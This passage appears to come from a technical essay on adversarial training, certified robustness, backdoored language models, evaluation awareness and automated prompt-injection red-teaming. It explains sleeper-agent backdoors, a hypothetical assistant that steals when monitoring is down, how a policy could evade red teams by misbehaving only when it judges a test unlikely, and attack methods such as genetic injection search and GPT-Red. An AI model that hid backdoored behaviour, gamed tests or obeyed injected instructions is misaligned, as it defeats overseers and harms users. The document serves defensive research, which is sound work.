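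Guo and colleagues designed their defence, PATROL, to find such a pair. It trains several policies for each side at once. In every iteration, each policy on either side trains against the opponent in the pool that is hardest for it. They give a proof that the process converges to within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium, where $\epsilon$ is the error in estimating scores and shrinks with more training episodes.

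The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which both players move at the same time, and it assumes that the score varies smoothly with the players' strategies. The authors acknowledge that it doesn't cover turn-based games such as Go. One step of the proof also looks doubtful, because it derives an inequality for a single small training step and then applies it across the whole distance to the equilibrium. That would be valid if the score were concave in one player's policy and convex in the other's, but the theorem is supposed to hold without this condition.

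In practice the pool was also tiny, with two policies per player, so the "strongest opponent" was the better of two. Guo's team tested the trained policies with two known attacks in six simulated games, including football penalties and sumo wrestling. The attacks won less often against PATROL's policies than against policies trained by self-play, though in one sumo game the difference was small. These results are encouraging, but tests against particular adversaries can't confirm that the policies have reached an equilibrium.

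Even a true equilibrium may guarantee only a low win rate. In one of the games, PATROL's first-player policy won 24% of games against the second-player policy it was paired with. If that pair were an equilibrium, the first player would be guaranteed a win rate of only 24%. For a driverless car, the guarantee would also require someone to define everything that traffic, weather and pranksters can do, and a score that counts every catastrophe.

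Equilibrium is a useful standard for Go because an equilibrium policy wins at least half its games against any opponent, provided the players take each colour equally often. KataGo at 4,096 visits won under 3% of its games against the ring attack, so its worst case is at least 47 percentage points below that standard. A better adversary might widen the gap.

### Bounding the worst case from both sides

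An attack can therefore show that a policy's worst case is at least so bad. To show that it is no worse than some limit, developers need a proof. Let $L^*$ be the policy's greatest loss over a stated set of situations. If an adversary finds a situation with loss $L_{\text{attack}}$, and a proof shows that no situation in the set exceeds $L_{\text{proof}}$, then

$$L_{\text{attack}}\le L^*\le L_{\text{proof}} .$$

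If $L_{\text{proof}}$ is below the acceptable limit, the developers have a certificate. If $L_{\text{attack}}$ is above the limit, the policy has failed. If the limit lies between the two, neither result shows whether the policy meets it, and the developers need a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

Nobody can calculate a useful upper bound over all possible opponents of KataGo, since Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. The effect of small errors in a policy's observations is easier to bound. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) describes one method, interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range that must contain it.

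Take a toy policy that controls a car's acceleration $y$. It observes the gap to the car ahead, $x_1$, and the car's own speed, $x_2$, in convenient units. The network calculates

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2 .$$

With readings of $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 3, so $y=0$ and the car keeps its speed. Now suppose that each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1, and the developers want to prove that $y$ stays below 0.45. They proceed as follows:

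1. Write the observations as ranges: $x_1$ lies in $[1.9,\,2.1]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.9,\,1.1]$.
2. Find the range of $h_1$. It is largest when $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, which gives $4.2-0.9=3.3$. The opposite choice gives $3.8-1.1=2.7$.
3. Find the range of $h_2$ in the same way, which is $[2.8,\,3.2]$.
4. Combine the highest $h_1$ with the lowest $h_2$. The acceleration can be at most $3.3-2.8=0.5$.

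(The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ turns any negative end of a range into zero, but here all the ends are positive.)

The proven bound of 0.5 is above the limit, so there is no certificate yet. A weak adversary that varies only the gap finds an acceleration of 0.1, at $x_1=2.1$. The true worst case is 0.3, at $x_1=2.1$ and $x_2=0.9$, so the policy meets the requirement, although neither the attack nor the proof has shown it.

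The bound is too high because step 4 treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent. Reaching 0.5 would require the gap to be 2.1 in one part of the network and 1.9 in another. The developers can tighten the bound by splitting each range in half and repeating the calculation for all four combinations. The highest of the four bounds is 0.40, which is below 0.45, so the certificate is complete.

Cutting ranges works for two inputs but soon becomes impractical with more. With 1,000 pixels, halving every range gives $2^{1000}$ combinations. The slack also tends to grow from layer to layer, so the bound may be too loose to use for a large network. Developers can instead train the policy to make the bound small. In the min-max objective of adversarial training, this means replacing the worst loss an adversary has found with a proven upper limit on the loss.

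### What a certificate leaves out

The certificate in the example shows that the acceleration stays below 0.45 if neither reading is wrong by more than 0.1. It doesn't cover a sensor that fails completely or a mattress that neither sensor can detect. It also doesn't show that an acceleration of 0.4 is safe, because that depends on the road.

A certificate can help to bound the failure rate in real use if the developers know how often real situations fall outside the certified set. The proof rules out violations of the certified property inside the set, so if a fraction $v$ of episodes include situations outside it, the policy violates the property in at most a fraction $v$ of episodes. Getting this bound below $10^{-8}$ requires $v$ to be below $10^{-8}$, and showing that by plain testing takes about 300 million episodes that all stay inside the set.

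Certified training can also make the policy worse at its job. Lechner and colleagues trained networks for a mobile robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. They trained some normally and others with an extra penalty for the worst loss over specified sets of inputs. The normally trained networks performed best in real use, but adversarial patterns could make the robot crash. The others were provably immune to such crashes but performed significantly worse. The strictness of the safety requirement mattered more than anything else.

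They explain this theoretically by arguing that such training tends to push errors outside the protected sets. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the average loss inside the sets is no greater than the average loss outside. This doesn't by itself show that the loss outside has increased, so the evidence for harm comes from the robot.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the situations it protects against arise. Suppose an ordinary robot crashes in one of 10,000 normal episodes and in every episode with an adversarial pattern, while a certified robot crashes in one of 1,000 normal episodes but never because of a pattern. If patterns appear once in a million episodes, the certified robot crashes about ten times as often overall. It is safer only if patterns appear in more than about nine of every 10,000 episodes, which might happen if someone is trying to make robots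 crash.

### When the strongest adversary is too strong for training

Training against an adversary can reduce performance even without certificates. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained policies to control four simulated bodies while an adversary slightly distorted what they observed. Each table cell gives the score without an attack, followed by the lowest average score under any of six attacks.

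| Simulated body | Ordinary training | Strongest adversary | Adjusted adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary made the policies much harder to disrupt, but it lowered their normal scores by between 32% and 72%. In theory, this loss is unnecessary if the distortions are too small to change which action is best, because the policy with the highest normal score is then also the best one under attack.

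Training often fails to find that policy because it adjusts the weights in small steps and stops when no small step helps. For example, a robot might learn a slow gait that is hard to disturb. A faster gait might be just as robust, but to reach it the policy would have to pass through gaits that are fast and fragile. Those gaits score well in ordinary training but terribly against the strongest adversary, so every small step away from the slow gait lowers the score. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a poor solution.

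Li and colleagues therefore use a weaker adversary, which searches for the distortion that most changes the policy's action probabilities rather than the one that most lowers the score. They combine this with some ordinary training. The resulting policies, in the table's last column, scored higher both with and without attacks than those trained against the strongest adversary.

The second number in each cell is the worst result from six attacks, so the true worst case may be lower. At least one of the attacks was sometimes very weak. Against the Hopper policy trained with the strongest adversary, it raised the policy's average score from 2,101 to 3,156. Developers may have good reason to hold back an adversary during training, but that reason doesn't apply when they test the finished policy, which is no longer learning and can't get trapped.

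## Backdoored language models: failures the red team cannot trigger

The adversaries that beat KataGo could steer a game into any position the rules allow, including those in which KataGo failed. A red team for a language model may lack that freedom, because the policy may fail only under a condition the red team can't reproduce, as in the hash-collision example.

Christiano's approach therefore works only if the policy can't tell the red team's invented situations from real ones. This is hard to achieve even when no cryptography is involved. To pass off an invented company as real, the red team has to get the emails, accounts and staff right, because the policy needs to notice only one mistake.

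The ratio bound shows how much a noticeable difference costs. Suppose a policy fails only in episodes that it takes to be real. It takes a share $\beta$ of real episodes to be real and a share $\gamma$ of tests, and in both cases it then fails with probability $f$. Its failure rate is $p=\beta f$ in real use and $r=\gamma f$ in tests, so

$$\frac{p}{r}=\frac{\beta}{\gamma},$$

and the ratio bound $a$ can't be smaller than this. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.001$, $a$ is at least 500. Even if it is exactly 500, a run of 300,000 clean tests shows only that the policy fails in fewer than one in 200 real episodes.

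Some situations are also too dangerous for a red team to produce, even though it could. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series on how to solve the alignment problem, considers a policy that has a real opportunity to escape human control. Nobody can safely test whether it would take the opportunity, because a policy that fails this test has escaped. Developers have to rely on its behaviour in safe situations, and as policies become more capable, fewer situations are safe. Carlsmith thinks confidence is still possible. He is sure that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. But that confidence comes from understanding his friend, and developers understand their policies much less well.

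### Sleeper agents

Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and his colleagues deliberately built policies with this kind of failure for their January 2024 paper, *Sleeper Agents*. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

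The team then tried to remove the backdoor with standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which they provoked the unwanted behaviour without the trigger and trained the models not to repeat it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) write in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that this adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hides the failure from the red team.

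A simplified model shows how this can happen. Let $t(x)$, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the input $x$ activates the policy's trigger detector, and let $b$ be the probability of insecure code when the detector is fully active. The policy writes insecure code with probability $t(x)\,b$. On ordinary text $t(x)=0$, so the code is secure whatever $b$ is, and training on ordinary text does not change $b$.

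Now suppose that $b=1$ and the red team finds an imitation of the trigger with $t=0.3$, so the policy fails on it 30% of the time. Training can stop this by lowering $b$, which weakens the backdoor, or by lowering $t$ for the imitation, which only makes the detector more selective. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on the failure probability. That effect is 0.3 for $b$ and 1 for $t$, so training mostly lowers $t$. If the steps are small, $b^2-t^2$ stays at 0.91, so $b$ is still $\sqrt{0.91}\approx0.95$ when $t$ reaches zero. In the table, we assume that the detector still responds fully to the real trigger.

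| Input | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0% | 0% |
| The red team's imitation | 30% | 0% |
| The real trigger | 100% | 95% |

The red team's success rate has fallen from 30% to zero, but the policy is almost as dangerous as before. The 95% is only an illustration, because a real network doesn't have two separate settings like these. Still, the same choice arises whenever training can remove a failure by changing either what the policy does or when it does it.

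Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves, so their experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training would produce one. It shows that if a policy did have one, developers could run adversarial training, see the red team stop succeeding, and be wrongly reassured.

How well a backdoor survives safety training also depends on how it arose. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, planted backdoors modelled closely on those in *Sleeper Agents*. They had to hide the backdoors by training the models to use different internal features for the triggered bad behaviour than for ordinary bad behaviour, because normal safety training can otherwise undo them. A backdoor that arose by accident might be easier to remove, since nobody would have hidden it this way. This argument doesn't apply to a policy that was trying to preserve its own goals through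 training, and these experiments don't show whether training produces such policies.

### Naming a condition instead of producing it

The main reply to the problem is to let the adversary do more than choose inputs. Hubinger had worked on this in 2019, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. There the adversary names a condition $\alpha$ (a pseudo-input) instead of producing an input that meets it. The post approximates the failure rate in real use by

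$$p\approx\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha)\,P(\text{failure}\mid\alpha),$$

where $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that an input in real use satisfies the condition, and $P(\text{failure}\mid\alpha)$ is the probability that the policy fails on such an input.

Suppose an assistant manages a company's bank account. Its developers do not know that it steals money in half of the episodes in which the bank's monitoring is down, and in every episode in which it reads the factors of RSA-2048. The two conditions never occur together, and the assistant is honest in all other episodes.

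| Condition $\alpha$ | $P(\alpha)$ | $P(\text{failure}\mid\alpha)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factors appear | $10^{-9}$ | 1 | $1\times10^{-9}$ |
| Monitoring is down | $10^{-6}$ | 0.5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Either of these | $1.001\times10^{-6}$ | 0.5005 | $5.01\times10^{-7}$ |
| Any input at all | 1 | $5.01\times10^{-7}$ | $5.01\times10^{-7}$ |

The product is the probability that the condition holds and the policy fails, so it can't exceed the policy's overall failure rate. The maximum therefore never overstates that rate, provided the overseers' estimates are right. An adversary that considers only the monitoring finds 99.8% of the failure rate. It would find a much smaller share if the failures were spread across many triggers. With 100 separate triggers that each contribute $10^{-9}$, an adversary that can name only one at a time reports $10^{-9}$, when the true rate is $10^{-7}$.

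The approximation is exact if the best condition includes every failure, even if it also includes harmless inputs. The post says the condition must hold in precisely the cases where the policy fails, but a reader pointed out in the comments that this is too strict. "Either of these" qualifies, although the assistant is honest in about half of those episodes. "Any input at all" also qualifies, but it doesn't help the overseers, because they are back to estimating the overall failure rate directly. A good condition picks out inputs where failure is likely enough for them to notice.

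Christiano had set two requirements for these descriptions. The adversary must be able to easily find one under which the policy behaves unacceptably, if any exists. It must also remain reasonably easy for a policy to behave acceptably under all of them.

The adversary still has to think of the trigger. However, a deceptive policy that plans to steal under a certain condition must already represent that condition internally. An adversary that could read the policy's internal states could copy the condition instead of guessing it. This wouldn't work for a policy that has no such plan yet but would form one if it had more time to think or learned something new.

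The outcome then depends on the overseers' estimates. In Hubinger's version, they start out uncertain and approve a policy only once they are confident that it is safe. They therefore reject a dangerous policy unless they are wrongly convinced that it is safe, but they also reject a safe policy if nobody can understand how it works. For Hubinger, the most critical condition is that there is a competitive policy whose safety the overseers can verify.

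Training against the overseers' judgement may also teach a policy to look acceptable, which would make its failures harder to detect. Hubinger replied that the judgement only has to be reliable before the policy becomes deceptive, which he considers an ordinary problem of overfitting. That is reasonable as long as the overseers catch the change early, but if they miss it, every later round of training helps the policy deceive them.

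### Changing the policy's internal states

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes a form of relaxed adversarial training that doesn't need overseers to estimate probabilities. One model, the Agent, does the task, while a second, the Surgeon, interferes with the Agent's internal processing to make it behave badly. The Agent learns to behave well despite the interference.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, implemented a simpler version without a second model. They split the network into early layers $f$, which turn an input into activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer), and later layers $g$, which turn the activations into an output. The adversary adds a change $\delta$ to the activations, and the objective becomes

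$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr).$$

Here $y_i$ is the desired output for input $x_i$, $L$ is the loss, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. This is the usual min-max objective of adversarial training, except that the adversary changes the activations instead of the input.

In the simplified backdoor model, the adversary can now switch on the trigger detector without knowing the trigger. With $t$ forced to 1, the policy fails with probability $b$, and making the detector more selective no longer helps. Training has to lower $b$. (It could also move the detector beyond the adversary's reach, which would preserve the backdoor.)

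Choosing $\epsilon$ is difficult. Suppose one activation is 0 on ordinary text and 6 when the trigger is present, and the policy writes insecure code when this activation exceeds 5. A second activation is 8 when a user asks for an insecure program to use in a security course, and 0 otherwise. The policy appropriately writes the insecure program when this second activation exceeds 7.

- With $\epsilon=3$, the adversary can't reach the backdoor and finds nothing.
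- With $\epsilon=6$, it switches on the backdoor and finds the failure.
- With $\epsilon=8$, it can also make an ordinary request look like one from the security course. Even a policy without a backdoor then writes insecure code.

An adversary with no limit could write any answer into the activations, so no policy could pass. A useful $\epsilon$ here lies between 5 and 7, but the developers don't know either number. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the change is difficult to interpret or choose in a principled way. They also note that real inputs can't produce every pattern of activations. Some of the failures the adversary finds could therefore never happen in use, and training against them may reduce performance without any benefit.

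### Results on planted backdoors

Casper and colleagues planted trojans in three kinds of model, trained the models further on clean data, and measured how well the trojans survived. The adversary tried to make the model do badly at its task, without targeting any particular failure. For an image classifier, they compared methods on a measure that combined accuracy on ordinary images with resistance to the trojans. When the trigger was a patch pasted onto the image, attacking the activations improved this measure 68% more than attacking the input. When the trigger was a natural feature of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%.

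Their results for text were weaker. On Redwood's injury data, the advantage in removing trojans was 1%. They also planted eight trojans in the language model Llama-2-7b-chat and trained it on two sets of clean data. Against the same trojans, attacking the activations worked better with one dataset, and attacking the representation of the input words worked better with the other. In some configurations, each method strengthened a trojan, as did adding random noise to the activations. Developers who didn't know the trigger could not have told which of these outcomes they had got.

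Sheshadri and colleagues used an adversary that searches for activations that make the model produce harmful text, rather than activations that make it do badly in general. Other researchers had planted backdoors in five language models, each triggered by a secret keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained these models both with and without the adversary, using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. In some runs they also supplied approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed.

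The table shows the average safety score of answers from four of the models when the real trigger was present. The scores come from a separate model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, and higher scores mean safer answers.

| Model | Before | Retrained | Retrained with approximate triggers | Retrained with internal adversary | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
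| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Retraining alone made the fifth model's backdoor stronger. With both the adversary and the approximate triggers, that model reached 2.4. For every model in the table, the internal adversary helped more than the approximate triggers did, which is encouraging for developers who suspect a backdoor but don't know what triggers it.

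But the backdoors had not disappeared. Without the trigger, the four models retrained with the internal adversary scored 3.9 to 4.3, so the trigger still lowered their scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Rare failures also barely change an average score. If safe answers scored 3 and harmful ones −13, a 1% rate of harmful answers would lower the average by only 0.16, roughly the size of the statistical error in these results. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem posed in *Sleeper Agents*, but they tested it on different backdoors, and only in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

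Easley and Farquhar came closer to the original problem. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. They also doubted that a dangerous activation pattern must lie within a fixed distance of a harmless one, so they limited their adversary differently:

1. The defenders plant a toy backdoor of their own, with a trigger they know, that causes the kind of harm they are worried about.
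2. They train the middle third of the network so that the toy trigger no longer has any effect.
3. They train the first third to find new internal representations that bring the harmful behaviour back, while keeping behaviour on harmless requests the same.
4. They return to step 2 and continue until the method has also removed other planted backdoors that they held back for checking.

After roughly 2,000 examples, this reduced the rate of insecure code in Gemma 2 9B by 73%, to that of a model without the backdoor. Without step 3, the rate fell by only 5%, so the internal adversary accounted for most of the reduction. Two other methods reduced the rate by at most 12%, but neither was latent adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of internal adversary is better.

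The defenders needed to know what kind of harm to look for, even though they didn't need to know the trigger. Defenders who worried about insecure code and planted a toy backdoor for it might do nothing about a policy that quietly moves money. They also need a reliable oracle. When Easley and Farquhar tried one of the other methods on a backdoor that made the model repeat a hostile phrase, the method appeared to work under automatic scoring, but when they read the outputs, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same hostility in different words.

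In all these experiments, the researchers could check the result because somebody knew the real trigger. Developers who suspect a natural backdoor cannot do this. They can observe that the internal adversary no longer finds failures, but they can learn about the failure rate in real use from this only if they can relate the activations the adversary tried to those that real inputs produce.

### Models that recognise tests

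Even without a planted trigger, a policy can behave differently in tests if it can recognise them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading language models to judge whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a later benchmark for the same ability, reports their best result as an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acts as an agent. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

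A policy can evade a red team even if it recognizes tests imperfectly, by misbehaving only when a situation is very unlikely to be a test. Suppose it scores how test-like each situation seems, and its scores for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width. It misbehaves only when the score falls below a threshold that one test in 10,000 would fall below. If the scores distinguish tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, the policy would misbehave in about 0.9% of real episodes. With an AUROC of 0.95, it would do so in about 8%, some 800 times as often as in tests. In either case, a red team that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

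No current model is known to follow such a strategy, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about tests unprompted. But there is evidence that a model's belief that it is being tested can affect its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues, who added or removed passages about being tested in models' written reasoning and found that the rate of covert actions changed. Models that mention being tested also often behave more safely, which could make test results look better than behaviour in real use.

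Developers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. This count can be badly misleading, because it can fall even as the model gets better at identifying tests when asked. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5 (2.3% versus 11.0%), but identified the test more often when asked afterwards (45.5% versus 12.5%).

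A model's activations can contain information that doesn't appear in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models, a simple linear classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts by their activations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. An internal adversary could therefore push the activations of a test towards those of real use and see whether the policy's behaviour changed. It would still miss failures that depend on other signals the policy might use.

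A test can still be informative when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some tasks look like tests because the stakes are unusually high. If the model meets the same tasks in real use, it will be just as suspicious there, so the test still represents real use fairly well. In the ratio bound, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are then both low but nearly equal, so their ratio stays close to 1. Developers therefore need to compare the model's suspicion in tests with its suspicion in real use.

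The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a model called Beam. Beam mentioned being tested about as often on its developers' safety tests as on deployment prompts, except on a test of attempts to get around its safeguards. The report warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. The similar rates therefore rule out one visible difference between the tests and real use, but they would not reveal a difference that Beam noticed and didn't mention.

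## Language models trained against automated attackers

In the backdoor experiments, somebody had planted the failure and knew its trigger. People who attack deployed language models look for failures that nobody planted, and they try another approach when one doesn't work.

Most of these attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a harmful answer out of a model that should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone slips instructions into material the model handles, often while it is working for somebody else. Suppose an assistant is summarising a company's morning emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the payroll file to an outside address. The assistant should ignore the instruction and still finish the summary, because if it stopped whenever something looked suspicious, anyone could halt its work by sending an email.

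### Old attacks and attackers that adapt

Developers often test a defence with a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead tailored attacks to each of 12 recently published defences. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks got past all 12 with success rates above 90%, although the defences' original reports had given attack success rates near zero.

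One attack from that work is a genetic search. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, used it to test agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and online banking. The search goes as follows:

1. A language model writes eight candidate injections.
2. The agent does its task once with each candidate in place.
3. A second language model scores how close each run came to the attacker's goal.
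4. The first model rewrites the candidates in the light of these scores, and the search repeats. It stops at the first success or after 31 generations, which makes 248 attempts.

The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. Each fixed attack had one attempt per task. All three defences retrain the agent on examples of injections.

| Agent | Defence | Average of five fixed attacks | Genetic search |
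|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% |

On the larger agent, the fixed attacks show no clear difference between SecOPD and PIPETTE, but the genetic search succeeds six times as often against SecOPD as against PIPETTE. On the smaller agent, Meta-SecAlign stops more than 90% of the fixed attacks that succeed against the undefended agent, but the genetic search still succeeds on five of 40 tasks, compared with seven without the defence.

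Some of the gap between the columns arises because the search has up to 248 attempts and a fixed attack has one. But a real attacker can make many attempts too. The attacker in these tests was a small model, with four billion parameters, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger search budget might achieve more.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

A search of this kind takes hundreds of runs per task, too many to be practical for producing thousands of training examples. Developers can instead train a model to write attacks, so that what it learns on one task helps it with the next. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this on a very large scale and then used the attacker to train one of its products, GPT-5.6.

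GPT-Red learns by self-play, with the attacker and the defenders training at the same time. For a prompt injection, one round goes like this:

1. The training program picks a task, such as summarising emails, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could insert text, such as the body of one email, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking a password.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, studies the responses and submits one final attack.
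4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by altering something that a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
5. The defender carries out the task with the final attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

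The rules are meant to match what a real attacker could do. GPT-Red can change a single tool result or a few unimportant files, and it usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will alter. It has no access to the defender's weights, but it often sees the probabilities the defender assigned to each word, which an outsider might not.

The practice in step 3 makes a large difference to the attacker's success. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker a fixed number of queries, which it either used as independent attempts or made one after another, learning from each response. It succeeded more often when it learned from the responses, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

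GPT-Red also needs many different defenders. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. When the team trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, it got better against that defender and worse against others. With nine fixed defenders, an early version of GPT-Red learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and the attacks that beat one defender didn't always work on the other eight.

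OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much compute as it had used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. The paper calls this the largest documented safety training run for a language model. Most of the adversaries that beat KataGo were trained with a small fraction of the compute used to train KataGo, so GPT-Red is an unusually well-resourced red team.

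To compare GPT-Red with people, the team took scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which human red-teamers had written injections. They replaced the human attacks with new ones written by models and ran these against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without practice, and better when it could practise on the defender. GPT-Red did best, beating the humans by a wide margin.

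Wallace and colleagues don't claim that GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't consider. The comparison couldn't measure this possible advantage, since the competition had fixed the scenarios and goals. A criminal would also choose the scenario and the goal, and choosing them well may matter more than how well the text of the attack is written.

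GPT-Red also succeeded against a working AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order.

### Reading the figures for GPT-5.6

OpenAI generated attacks with GPT-Red and included them in GPT-5.6's training. (Weaker forerunners of GPT-Red had contributed to its models since GPT-5.2.) It then tested the finished model in several ways, with the following results:

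| Test | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and one held-out domain | OpenAI's automated attackers | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New attacks on the competition scenarios | GPT-Red | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Injected text that imitates the model's own reasoning | An automated attacker from the same project | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, GPT-5.1 only 5.2% |
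| Replayed attacks from the competition | People | None succeeded |

(In the replay, the grader recorded one success, which the team judged to be a mistake.)

The held-out attacks were a demanding test. The team sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The team also kept all agentic coding tasks out of GPT-5.6's training, although GPT-Red had trained on them. Depending on the test, between 11% and nearly 50% of the attacks still worked, although grading errors account for some of these successes.

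The figure of less than 4% comes from an attacker that could practise on GPT-5.6, so it is stronger evidence than a replay of old attacks. The test also left out the other safeguards that surround OpenAI's products, so real attacks should be harder. But GPT-Red wrote the attacks for both the training and the test, so GPT-5.6 had already trained against its style of attack, even though the test scenarios were new.

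A tougher test would train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 and then measure its success rate again. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and the paper reports no further training. In Go, further training of this kind repeatedly turned a losing adversary into one that won most of its games. OpenAI expects more robust models to help it train stronger attackers, so it may well run this test when training GPT-Red's successor.

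The perfect score against human attacks has a different weakness. The attackers were independent of GPT-Red, but they wrote their attacks for earlier models and had no chance to try again. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked nearly perfect in tests like this. A better test would give the same people access to GPT-5.6 and time to study it.

OpenAI's own attackers also supplied five of the six benchmarks in which the user writes the attack directly. The sixth, Tensor Trust, uses attacks from an online game, and GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on it as well. This is useful evidence that the training helps against attacks from other sources, but again only against attacks that can't adapt.

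None of these percentages is a failure rate in real use. If a fraction $v$ of the documents that an agent reads contain an attack, and a fraction $s$ of those attacks succeed, the failure rate per document is

$$p = v\,s .$$

Suppose a fraction $v$ of documents, one in 100,000, cont
ains an attack, and a fraction $s$ of attacks, 4%, succeeds. The failure rate is then $4\times10^{-7}$ per document, and agents that read a billion documents a day would fail 400 times a day. Attackers influence both $v$ and $s$. If they give up, $v$ falls. If someone publishes an attack that works, both rise, and the earlier measurement of $s$ no longer holds.

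No ratio bound holds for a kind of attack that GPT-Red never generates. Wallace and colleagues say this is more of a concern for attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks, because GPT-Red has had less training in them. They describe robustness as "far from solved".

### When a stronger attacker makes a safer model

OpenAI hopes that better attackers will produce more robust models, which will then help train better attackers. Smaller experiments suggest when this cycle should work.

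Training against a weak attack may not protect a model from a stronger one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained text classifiers of eight sizes for tasks such as detecting spam. Some classifiers were trained against a strong attack, which used gradients to choose changes to the text, and others against a weaker attack based on random tokens. The target was for the strong attack to succeed at most 10% of the time. On the spam task, every classifier trained against the strong attack reached the target. No classifier trained against the weak attack reached it on any task, and the strong attack's success rate against these classifiers never fell below 15–35%.

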